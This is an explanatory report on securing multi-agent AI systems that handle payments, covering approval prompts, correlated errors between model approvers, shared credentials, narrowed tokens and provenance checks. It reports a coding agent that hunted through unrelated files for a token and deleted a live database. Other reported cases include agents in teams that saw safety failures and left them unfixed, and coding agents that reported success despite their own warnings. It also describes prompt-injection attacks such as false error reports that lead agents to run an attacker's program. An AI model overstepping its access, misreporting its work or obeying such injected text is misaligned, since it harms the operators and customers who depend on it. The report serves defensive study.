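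Fewer approval prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, another saw only the actions that a model forwarded, and a third set its own rules in advance.

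| Who decided which actions to ask about | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model | 10.0 | 46% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

People with their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided everything, yet approved far more of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, so the effectiveness of those rules depended on the answers they gave later. The groups are not perfectly comparable, since Yan added participants to this third group later and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Some participants may also have wanted the $12 insurance.

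Many people stop answering prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command that ran a script without showing what the script did.

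*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The company's prompts should therefore describe effects and recent changes, such as new bank details for the supplier. People do look more closely at some requests. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A supervisor might review one plan for the month's payments more carefully than forty separate prompts.

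### Adding a second approver

Another common response is to require two approvals. Let *p* be the probability that each approver wrongly approves a harmful request, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. Write *A* = 1 if the first approver makes the error and 0 otherwise, and define *B* in the same way for the second. The probability that both make the error is the average of the product *AB*, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance. Each variable has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so

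$$P(\text{both wrongly approve}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.1, this is 1 percent if *r* = 0 and 5.5 percent if *r* = 0.5. If *r* = 1, it is 10 percent, the same as with one approver.

The second approver also refuses some good requests. Suppose each approver refuses 2 percent of them and *r* is 0.5 for these errors too. Of the 10,000 requests, a single approver would refuse about 200 good ones and let through an average of 1 harmful one. The pair would refuse about 298 good requests and let through an average of 0.55 harmful ones. If the two approvers' errors were independent, those figures would be about 396 and 0.1.

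Two copies of one model have a high *r* because they learned the same things from the same data. Suppose a model approves one in ten bad invoices. If it always approves the same kind of bad invoice and refuses the rest, *r* = 1 and a second copy catches nothing the first missed. If its errors are random, *r* = 0 and a second copy helps as much as an independent reviewer would. Real models fall in between, because random sampling makes some answers vary but does not remove a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

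Two studies measured the correlation in panels of models that judged the same material:

| Pair of approvers | Measured *r* | Both wrong if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different model families, product labels | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Mostly different families, reading comprehension | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same model family, product labels | 0.53 | 5.8% |

The figures on product labels come from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. The other figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used nine models from seven families. Neither study involved payments, and both counted every kind of error, so the last column is only a rough guide. It still suggests that choosing a different model family helps, but much less than the ideal of 1 percent would imply.

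In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to find out why models make similar mistakes. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. A company that picks the best model from each of two vendors may therefore find that the two models' mistakes overlap more than it expected.

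More approvers do not solve the problem. For *k* judges with average correlation *r*, both panel studies estimate the number of independent votes as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Voting did even worse in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate and the best single model was 90.5 percent accurate. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat each of its members, so voting can help, but the company should test its own pair before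 it relies on two signatures.

### Separate evidence

Even two very different models can make the same mistake if they read the same false invoice. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested payment approvers that read different records. There were twelve approvers, one for each pairing of four small models with three sources: the invoice email, the supplier record in the accounting system and the supplier's own website. Whenever an attack reliably led approvers to accept a fraudulent payment, all those it misled had read the same source.

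Zanolini then compared rules that count approvals with a rule that requires approvals based on at least two sources. With four approvers per source, a counting rule needs at least five approvals to be sure they don't all rest on one false source, but two are enough if they rest on different sources. On new data, the two-source rule refused 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best counting rule refused 7.4 percent and was no safer.

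In the worst case, the two-source rule failed because an attack made so many approvers reject a good payment that the remaining ones had all read the same source. Adding a conventional program that compared the payment with the supplier record fixed this for the attacks in the study. The rule also cannot catch a payment that matches every record but should not be made, such as one that a deceived employee has properly ordered.

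Accountants have long matched the order, the delivery note and the invoice for the same reason. One of the company's approvers could read the invoice while the other reads the purchase order and the supplier record. This check works only if the bookkeeping agent cannot change the bank details in that record.

### Shared responsibility

Extra reviewers can also make each agent less thorough. People who would act alone often do nothing when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this effect in teams of Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the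 agents had to choose between them.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. Many treated the problem as outside their assigned part.

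Reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. It worked better to name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any part of it. Across the five models, Srinivasan and colleagues estimated these gains over an ordinary team:

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
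|---|---|
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points |

Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between the team and the single agent. That share may be too high, because the model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The safety lead alone also gave uneven results, and combining it with a document was more reliable. All the models were versions of Claude, and none of the tasks involved approving payments.

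The same thing could easily happen with an invoice. The mail agent leaves checking the sender to the bookkeeping agent, which leaves it to the supervisor, which treats any draft from a whitelisted agent as already checked. The company could make one supervisor responsible for the whole payment, including where the bank details came from, and let it open any record. If this supervisor finds an error, it should send the draft back with a reason. The safety lead in the experiment corrected what it found, but doing that here would break the separation of duties.

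## When agents share credentials

A supervisor can be responsible for a payment only if the gateway can distinguish the supervisor from the workers. Suppose the company gives its three agents one API key, labelled "finance-agents". The agents still have different prompts and jobs, but the gateway identifies callers by their credentials, so it can't tell which agent is calling.

### One entry for three agents

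Call the shared key *k*. For a high-impact call, the gateway tests whether the caller is in *S*. Since every caller is now *k*, the test has the same answer for all three agents:

$$k \in S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{all three may pay} \qquad\qquad k \notin S \;\Rightarrow\; \text{none may pay}$$

If *k* is not in *S*, no large invoice gets paid. Somebody will notice this within days and probably fix it by adding *k* to *S*. From then on, the mail agent, which reads messages from strangers, can send money.

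More generally, a shared key must have every permission that any of its holders needs. If the company adds a fourth agent to delete old records and gives it the same key, the other three can delete records too, even though nobody decided to allow this and no list shows it.

Shared credentials also break separation of duties. The gateway refuses an approval from the agent that made the request. When the bookkeeping agent and the supervisor share a key, every approval appears to come from the requester, so the gateway must either refuse them all or drop the check. Adding a name to each request does not help, because the gateway cannot verify the name. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities*, shared API keys give agents "enough ambiguity to be impersonated".

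Shared credentials also make it harder to trace an action to one agent. If $4,200 goes to the wrong account, the log shows that "finance-agents" made the payment, so the company has to investigate three agents instead of one. Network addresses might narrow the search, but not if the agents run on the same machine. NIST considers this problem most serious where a party must not be able to deny an action later, as with payments and health records.

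A shared key causes the most trouble when the company has to revoke it quickly. Suppose an administrator suspects that an attacker controls the mail agent. Deleting *k* from the lists stops the attacker but also interrupts the other two agents' work, while leaving it in place lets the attacker keep making payments. The administrator could issue a new key, but it must reach only the other two agents. If all three load their key from the same file, the attacker gets the new key too.

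### How sharing raises the risk

Sharing also makes it more likely that an attacker gets the key at all. Suppose 20 agents hold it, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of falling to an attacker in a year. The key stays safe only if all 20 do, so the chance of exposure is

$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

If only the supervisor holds the key, the chance is 2 percent.

| Agents holding the key | Chance of exposure in a year |
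|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 7 | 13.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% |
| 50 | 63.6% |

Separate keys limit what an attacker can steal, though they don't make a compromise less likely. With 20 agents, there is still a 33 percent chance that at least one is compromised, but it will usually be a worker whose key doesn't authorize large payments. Suppose an attacker with the supervisor's rights can steal $50,000 before anyone notices, and an attacker with a worker's rights can steal $2,500. With a shared key, the expected loss is about $16,600 a year. With separate keys, it is $1,950, of which $1,000 comes from the supervisor and $950 from the 19 workers.

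Both assumptions behind the 33 percent are questionable. Agents that run on the same model and read the same mail will often fall to the same attack, so their failures are less independent. In the extreme case, all 20 fall together or none do, and the chance of exposure is 2 percent however the company distributes its keys. The true figure is therefore between 2 and 33 percent. But a supervisor that never reads raw email should be harder to compromise than a worker that does. If its chance of compromise is 0.5 percent and the workers' stays at 2 percent, sharing raises the exposure from 0.5 to about 32 percent, a factor of 64 rather than 17.

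The calculation also treats exposure as a single event, but someone who copies a key can keep using it after the company has repaired the agent it came from. The damage continues until somebody replaces the key, which is tedious when it has 20 holders.

### How common sharing is

Three sources from 2026 give some idea of how many organisations do this. Companies that sell security or credential products produced or paid for all three.

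The most detailed source is a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports answers from 228 IT and security professionals, collected online in January. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Two of the questions were how an agent's identity "is typically represented when it performs an action" and how its access is typically determined.

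| Answer | Identity the agent acts under | What determines its access |
|---|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% | not offered |
| Shared or generic account | 43% | 11% |
| The agent's own identity or permissions | 36% | 18% |
| A human user's identity or permissions | 31% | 23% |
| Predefined rules or automation logic | not offered | 25% |
| Access not explicitly scoped | not offered | 4% |
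| Unsure | 12% | 16% |

The first column adds up to 174 percent because an organisation can use several kinds of identity at once. For the same reason, the 43 percent is the share of organisations where shared accounts are typical for some agents, not the share of agents that use them. It is easy to confuse with the 11 percent in the next column, but an organisation can give the first answer without the second, because an agent may log in with a shared account while a separate rule decides what it can do. The 43 percent matters more for a whitelist because the gateway looks up the identity an agent logs in with.

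The survey had 228 respondents, so even if they were a random sample of organisations, the margin of error on the 43 percent would be about six points either way. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Eighteen percent reported having no agents, but only 15 percent said their agents were not in production, so at least a few people seem to have answered questions about agents they didn't have.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the press release for the survey, puts the share at 68 percent. In the full results, that figure covers everyone who could not distinguish them "very clearly", including people who could do so fairly well. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

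Only 29 percent of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. To cut off an agent, 49 percent would disable its identity and 42 percent would shut down the computing environment it runs in. A third did not know how often they replaced their agents' credentials, and another 9 percent replaced them rarely or never.

The second source is a much larger survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs. In *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that about 30 percent gave agents the same ordinary credentials that other programs use, about four in ten had not worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents, and about a third had given every agent its own identity. Postman also has a product to sell here.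 In *Enterprises*, Chehab (2026) describes how the company built a credential manager called Passport for its own agents and then offered it to other companies.

Among companies that call themselves API-first, meaning that they design an API before the software around it, 43.2 percent let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0 percent of companies that are not API-first at all. The 43.2 percent is unrelated to Baron's 43 percent, which comes from a different question put to a different group. API-first companies run many more agents, and a company without agents can't share credentials among them, so the difference doesn't show that good API design leads to bad habits. API-first companies are also more likely to give each agent its own identity, so some must do both.

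Postman also found that fewer than a quarter of companies keep a list of the agents they run. The rest would have to find their agents before they could write the whitelist *W*.

The third source uses data from companies' systems instead of what companies report. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the data, which the security company Nudge Security drew from its customers. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44 percent had more than ten. Employees had built many of these agents inside project trackers, sales databases and similar tools. Some platforms gave the agent its own account, but often it ran on its creator's login or on a connection that a team shared. The logs then show the employee, so the company can't tell the person's actions from the agent's. Markovic gives no percentage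 for how often this happens, and Nudge Security's customers may not be typical.

These sources show that sharing credentials is common practice, but none shows how often a company that has supervisor agents lets workers use the supervisor's credential, which is the figure that matters most here. Sharing may be common partly because avoiding it takes more work. Copying an existing key takes a minute, while 23 percent of respondents in Baron's survey estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to three days, and 27 percent estimated four days or more.

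### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

Companies also share credentials without meaning to, because any program that can read a file can use the keys in it. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database this way on 24 April 2026.

According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found that its credentials didn't match. It searched unrelated files and found an API token for Railway, the company that hosted the database. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

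Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Railway's tokens had no such limits, so this one also worked for everything else, including deleting volumes. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, as saying that Railway gave no warning of this when it issued the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

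Crane is the source for most of the story, including the agent's search, and had reason to emphasise Railway's part in it. But Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database* confirms the central facts that the agent used a token stored on disk and deleted the volume with it. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

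The agent at SaaStr erased a database with access it already had, but PocketOS's coding agent went looking for more access. NIST warns that an agent that meets an obstacle may try many routes and pick up forgotten credentials on the way. PocketOS had never decided to trust its agent with the live database. A whitelist at a gateway would have made no difference, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway, which checked only that the token was valid.

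A token limited to web domains would have prevented the loss, since Railway would have refused the deletion. A token that lasted only an hour would probably have expired before the agent found it. A bound token, which works only with a matching private key, would have helped only if the agent could not read the key, and people tend to store the two in the same folder. Railway's first fix was to make deletions through its API take effect after 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. It is also working on narrower tokens.

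### What agent frameworks provide by default

PocketOS's token was broad by accident, but Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) write in *Delegation Without Trust* that many multi-agent systems pass around a broad token by design. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling what agents may do.

They start from a strict assumption, which is that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes their test if an agent in that state still cannot exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They test four threats:

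- a confused deputy, in which an agent misuses rights that it legitimately holds
- a stolen token that the attacker uses from elsewhere
- an injected instruction that leads an agent to use permissions outside its task
- a compromised sub-agent (an agent that another agent has given part of its job) with more authority than its part requires

Dantuluri and Sundi first built a simple system to represent common practice. Its main agent holds one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. No gateway checks the calls, so the only safeguard is the model's own reasoning. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable because the researchers had given the attacker control of the model. The result is useful only if real systems work the same way, so they also examined four widely used ones: the agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the Model Context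 Protocol's authorisation rules.

| System | How they examined it | Threats stopped by default, of 4 | Requirements met by default, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | 0 | 0 |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | 0 | 0 |
| Model Context Protocol, July 2026 | Read the specification | 0, and 1 in part | 1, and 5 in part |

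Under the eight requirements, authority must trace back to a person and only narrow as agents pass it on. Tokens must be short-lived and bound to their holders, and keys must change automatically. Revocation must take effect promptly, a tamper-evident log must cover every privileged action, and something other than the model must make the decisions. The protocol does best because it ties each token to one server, which limits where a thief can use it. But it has no rule that narrows authority when one agent delegates to another.

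A zero means a feature is missing, not that there is a bug. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can put a gateway in front of any of them. The evidence varies in strength because only LangGraph ran. The protocol's scores are the least certain, because the paper rates it differently on changing keys, revocation and logging in a second table that compares standards.

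Actual deployments may be less secure than the specification suggests. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40 percent offered their tools without authentication. A server without authentication cannot enforce any whitelist.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

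If agents have to pass authority to each other, each one should receive a token that covers only its own task. *Macaroons* (Birgisson et al., 2014) describes a way to do this with tokens called macaroons. Anyone who holds a macaroon can restrict it further without asking the issuer, but nobody can widen it.

It relies on HMAC, the fingerprint function with a secret key that Ma and Schmid use for approvals. The gateway has a secret *K* and computes a first signature from the token's identifier. Each added restriction, or caveat, produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

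$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The token contains the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest signature. Suppose the payments supervisor holds a macaroon with one caveat, *c*₁, "approved suppliers only". To have a helper pay one invoice, it adds *c*₂, "the paper supplier, at most $4,200", computes the new signature, *s*₂, and gives the helper the new token without *s*₁.

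When the helper makes a call, the gateway starts from *K*, recomputes every signature in order and compares the last one with *s*₂. If they match, it checks the call against both caveats. The helper could add a third caveat using only *s*₂, which it already has. It would need *s*₁ to remove *c*₂, and nobody knows how to compute *s*₁ from *s*₂.

Narrowing a token protects against a compromised helper but not against a compromised supervisor, which still has the original token. A macaroon is a bearer token unless one of its caveats requires the holder to prove its identity. The gateway must also be able to evaluate each caveat, which is easy for "at most $4,200" but not for "only if the invoice is genuine".

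### The broker

Dantuluri and Sundi combined narrowed tokens with the workload identities and bound tokens covered earlier. Their broker, about 160 lines of Python, sits between the agents and the tools, where the company has its gateway. Suppose the finance director asks the bookkeeping agent to prepare November's payments, and the bookkeeping agent needs the mail agent to fetch the invoices.

1. The director logs in, and the broker issues the bookkeeping agent a token to read the accounts inbox, read purchase records and draft payments.
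2. The bookkeeping agent asks the broker for a token for the mail agent that covers only the inbox. The broker checks that this is no more than the bookkeeping agent has.
3. The broker issues the new token, which expires soon and works only with the mail agent's workload identity.
4. The mail agent presents its token with each call. The broker checks the signature, the expiry time, the holder's identity, the caveats and whether anyone has revoked the token.
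5. The broker logs the call with the whole chain, from the director to the bookkeeping agent to the mail agent.

If an email now leads the mail agent to try to draft a payment, the broker rejects the request because the agent's token covers only the inbox. If an administrator revokes the bookkeeping agent's token, the mail agent's token also stops working, but other agents' tokens still work.

Unlike a macaroon, these tokens have to go back to the broker whenever an agent passes authority on. This lets the broker bind each token to its new holder and record the delegation. But agents can't delegate while the broker is down, and anyone who steals the broker's signing secret can forge a token for any agent.

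The broker blocked all four threats. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a caveat, using an expired token or delegating a token that belonged to another agent. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens, but nobody could expect to guess a signature of this kind in that many tries, so the test mainly rules out basic mistakes in how the program reads tokens.

To measure what a compromised sub-agent could do, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every run with the shared bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

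These two numbers follow almost entirely from the set-up. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the 8,100, and a synthetic environment ten times larger would have made the broker look ten times better. The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks they assigned, since the broker limited each sub-agent to exactly its task. They acknowledge this and emphasize the pattern instead. With a shared token, an attacker can reach more with every tool the company adds, but with narrowed tokens the attacker's reach depends only on the task. This pattern is convincing, and it would hold for any broker that worked correctly.

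The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, since one of the 1.5 actions might be a $50,000 payment. The claim to have blocked the confused deputy has the same problem. The broker stops an agent from misusing its rights only when the misuse falls outside its token. If the supervisor's token allows payments to any approved supplier, and an email persuades the supervisor to pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, the broker will allow the payment because the token covers it.

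The tests used no language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. In a real system, somebody has to decide how narrow each token should be. A bookkeeping agent that can't predict what the mail agent will need may request a token with all of its own permissions, and the broker will issue it because the request doesn't exceed the bookkeeping agent's authority. The experiment didn't test this problem, since its randomly generated tasks came with exact limits. Dantuluri and Sundi also haven't released the code, so others can't repeat the tests.

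Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A decision took 2.6 microseconds and issuing a token took 5.4. Both figures come from a laptop and exclude the network delay a separate broker would add, but even several milliseconds would be negligible next to the seconds a model can take to respond.

The attacker succeeded in one test, in which it could present the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as a stated assumption rather than a flaw, because every bound token depends on the identity it is bound to. It is still the limit most likely to matter in practice. For example, if SPIRE's registration entry names only an operating-system account that the company's three agents share, SPIRE cannot tell the agents apart. They would then be sharing a credential again, even though all the tokens were narrow, short-lived and correctly bound. Some of the 52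 percent of organisations in Baron's survey that use application or workload identities may be in this position, since an application's identity can cover every agent inside it.

### Replacing a shared key

The company can remove most of the risk without a broker. It can first create a new credential that only the supervisor holds, add it to *S*, and take the old shared key out of *S* but leave it in *W*. The workers carry on as before but can no longer make large payments. In the example with 20 agents, this step alone reduces an attacker's chance of gaining the supervisor's rights from 33 percent to 2 percent.

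The next step is to give each worker its own credential. This does less to prevent large losses, but it makes the log useful and lets an administrator cut off one agent without stopping the others. The old key should stay in *W* until the log shows that nothing uses it. Any call that still arrives with the old key comes from a program that somebody forgot to move or from someone who copied the key.

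Some outside services offer only one key per customer. If the company's bank is one of them, the gateway can keep that key in its vault and use it for any agent that has permission. All three agents' requests then reach the bank under the same key, so the gateway's log is the only record of which agent asked for a payment. The company has to keep that log for as long as it might need to dispute a payment.

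The company should also search its agents' machines for stray keys, including keys that seem harmless. PocketOS's token was for managing web addresses, and PocketOS could learn what else the token could do only by testing it or asking Railway.

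## When a supervisor is misled or compromised

Giving the supervisor its own credential stops the workers from making large payments themselves, so an attacker who wants one has to go through the supervisor. The attacker can steal the supervisor's credential, take control of the model that uses it, or get a worker to pass the supervisor a harmful request.

### What the gateway sees

An attacker who steals the supervisor's token can send the payment call from their own program. Binding the token to a private key makes this harder because the attacker also needs the key, but anyone who has both passes the check.

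When the attacker controls the model, the call still comes from the supervisor's own program, on the right machine and with the right key, and only the model's output has changed. The cause might be an instruction hidden in an invoice, a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before any task), or a false entry in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. Surapani and colleagues cite a study in which agents could be more vulnerable to false notes than to direct instructions, because the model treated an old entry as established context. The harmful text may therefore have been written weeks before the payment.

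When a worker passes on a harmful request, the supervisor's credential, program and instructions are intact. The supervisor reads a plausible draft, finds nothing wrong with it and makes the payment.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Caller the gateway identifies | Effect of replacing the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | A working copy of the credential | The payments supervisor | Ends the attacker's access |
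| Controlled model | What the supervisor writes | The payments supervisor | None, because the same model gets the new credential |
| Misled supervisor | Something a worker reads | The payments supervisor | None |

In all three cases auth(*c*) is true and *c* is in *S*, so the gateway allows the payment. The log entries look alike too, so an administrator has to cut off the supervisor before finding out which case it is. A controlled model needs a clean prompt and an empty memory. If a worker misled the supervisor, the company has to find the document behind the request and check every other payment that relied on it.

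A misled supervisor makes the same kind of error as one that simply misjudges a request, but the attacker chooses the error and can keep trying. Surapani and colleagues note that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for the quality of a text but not for irreversible actions, for this reason. Suppose the supervisor approves 3 percent of fraudulent drafts. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 50 of them has a good chance of getting at least one through:

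$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

### Where the read-only permission disappears

Surapani and colleagues' example of the invoice that triggers a payment shows how a worker can mislead a supervisor without breaking any rule. At the company, such a case might start when the finance director asks the bookkeeping agent to summarize the unpaid invoices, which only requires permission to read.

| Step | What happens | Permission in force |
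|---|---|---|
| 1 | The director asks for a summary of the invoices | Read only |
| 2 | The mail agent fetches the messages, including one from a stranger | Read only |
| 3 | The stranger's message asks for an urgent payment of $4,200 | Read only |
| 4 | The bookkeeping agent sends the supervisor a payment draft and doesn't mention that the director wanted only a summary | **The read-only limit is lost** |
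| 5 | The supervisor approves the draft, and the gateway sends the payment with a valid credential | Pay |
| 6 | The bank confirms the credential and moves the money | Pay |

The bookkeeping agent is allowed to draft payments, and the supervisor is allowed to approve them. The limit disappears at step 4 because it existed only in the director's request, and a payment draft has no field for it.

The company can prevent this particular loss fairly easily. When the director starts a task, the gateway numbers the task and records what it permits. Every later call must belong to a numbered task, and the gateway refuses any payment under a task that permits only reading, even if the supervisor has approved the payment.

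The gateway has to assign the number itself. If the bookkeeping agent is also paying October's invoices, it has two sources of authority, like Hardy's compiler, and could attach the stranger's payment to the wrong task. Running a separate copy of the agent for each task avoids this.

Task numbers don't help when the director asks the agents to pay the invoices, because the task then permits payments and the stranger only has to redirect one.

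### False error reports

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether hostile content could redirect a whole group of agents. Most of the systems it tested have an orchestrator, which reads the other agents' reports and decides which agent acts next. The orchestrator resembles the supervisor, except that it assigns work instead of approving it.

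In the attack, a user asks the system to open a file or web page containing a false error message, which says the system can see the content only by running it as a program. The agent that reads files reports the error. Because the orchestrator's job includes working around errors, it passes the task to the agent that runs code, which has permission to run programs and runs the attacker's program.

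Triedman and colleagues tried this on three frameworks for building groups of agents: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They used the default settings as far as possible and tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent, one of which is a fixed rota with no orchestrator. The program would have given the attacker remote control of the user's computer, but the researchers stopped each run at the point where it would have started. The table shows how often the systems reached that point after opening a malicious web page, with 60 runs for each combination:

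| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed rota | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper reports averages of 45 to 64 percent, but it appears to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages with those for local files. The averages calculated from the figures above are 67 to 77 percent for the three AutoGen set-ups.

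When a user directly asked for the harmful program, systems using GPT-4o never ran it, and they refused outright 72 percent of the time. The same systems ran the attacker's program in 58 to 90 percent of the web attacks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore offers little protection when the request looks like another agent's status report.

Some systems went ahead even after one of their agents had noticed the danger. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings into the program but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the program run. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment saying not to execute it, and a third agent executed it. The company should therefore have any agent's refusal stop the payment, so that other agents can't work around it.

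These systems had no gateway, and nobody had told the orchestrators to check requests for fraud, so a payments supervisor would probably do better. The attack is a form of prompt injection, because the agent reads the text of a false error message and follows it as an instruction. Triedman and colleagues present it as something different because three older injection templates succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the same systems, but that result shows only that those templates were weak.

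All four models date from 2024. Newer models resisted hostile text much better, though not completely, in Cheng and Tsao's single-agent test and in Uchibeke's bank simulation. Fake verification output caused most of the failures in Uchibeke's simulation. Like Triedman and colleagues' trick, it disguises an attacker's text as a report from the system itself.

Neither result shows how often a current model fails when another agent relays the false report. In January 2026, Ji and colleagues got one agent to misdirect another in three systems, including AutoGen, but gave no success rates.

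### Checking where a request came from

The main remedy researchers propose is to authorise a request by its provenance as well as its sender. The gateway would check whether the caller is a supervisor, who started the task, and which documents influenced the request.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a file, which may be routine tidying if it comes from the user and sabotage if it comes from a web page. A filter that checks only the wording has to block both or allow both. The framework therefore requires the instruction to come from an authenticated source. It also requires that the action serve the task and that information stay where it is permitted to go. If the director asks the agents to pay the paper supplier and a stranger emails them a new account number for the supplier, the task is genuine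 but the instruction to use that account has no authorised source.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two records for this. One shows who delegated authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and where it went. The accounts inbox appears in both, because the agents have permission to read it and strangers can write to it. For each call, the gateway would use the first record to check what authority is available and the second to decide whether the content behind the call may use that authority.

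Few organisations seem ready to do this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 percent of respondents could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The much higher figure in Baron's survey came from a looser question.

The hardest part is establishing which text caused an action. A program can record every document the supervisor read before a payment, but not which sentence caused the payment. Siu and colleagues define a function that would identify the instructions behind an action, but acknowledge that a perfect version may not exist.

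Some defences get around this by treating everything an agent has read as a possible cause of what it does next. Others keep untrusted text away from the agent that makes the decisions.

### SEAgent: rules about paths

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, cautiously treats everything an agent has read as a possible cause. Before any agent runs, someone labels each tool by what it acts on (local data, the outside world or a physical object), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels record whether its output is private and whether anyone has vetted it. Agents and document databases are also labeled either "trusted" or "unfiltered".

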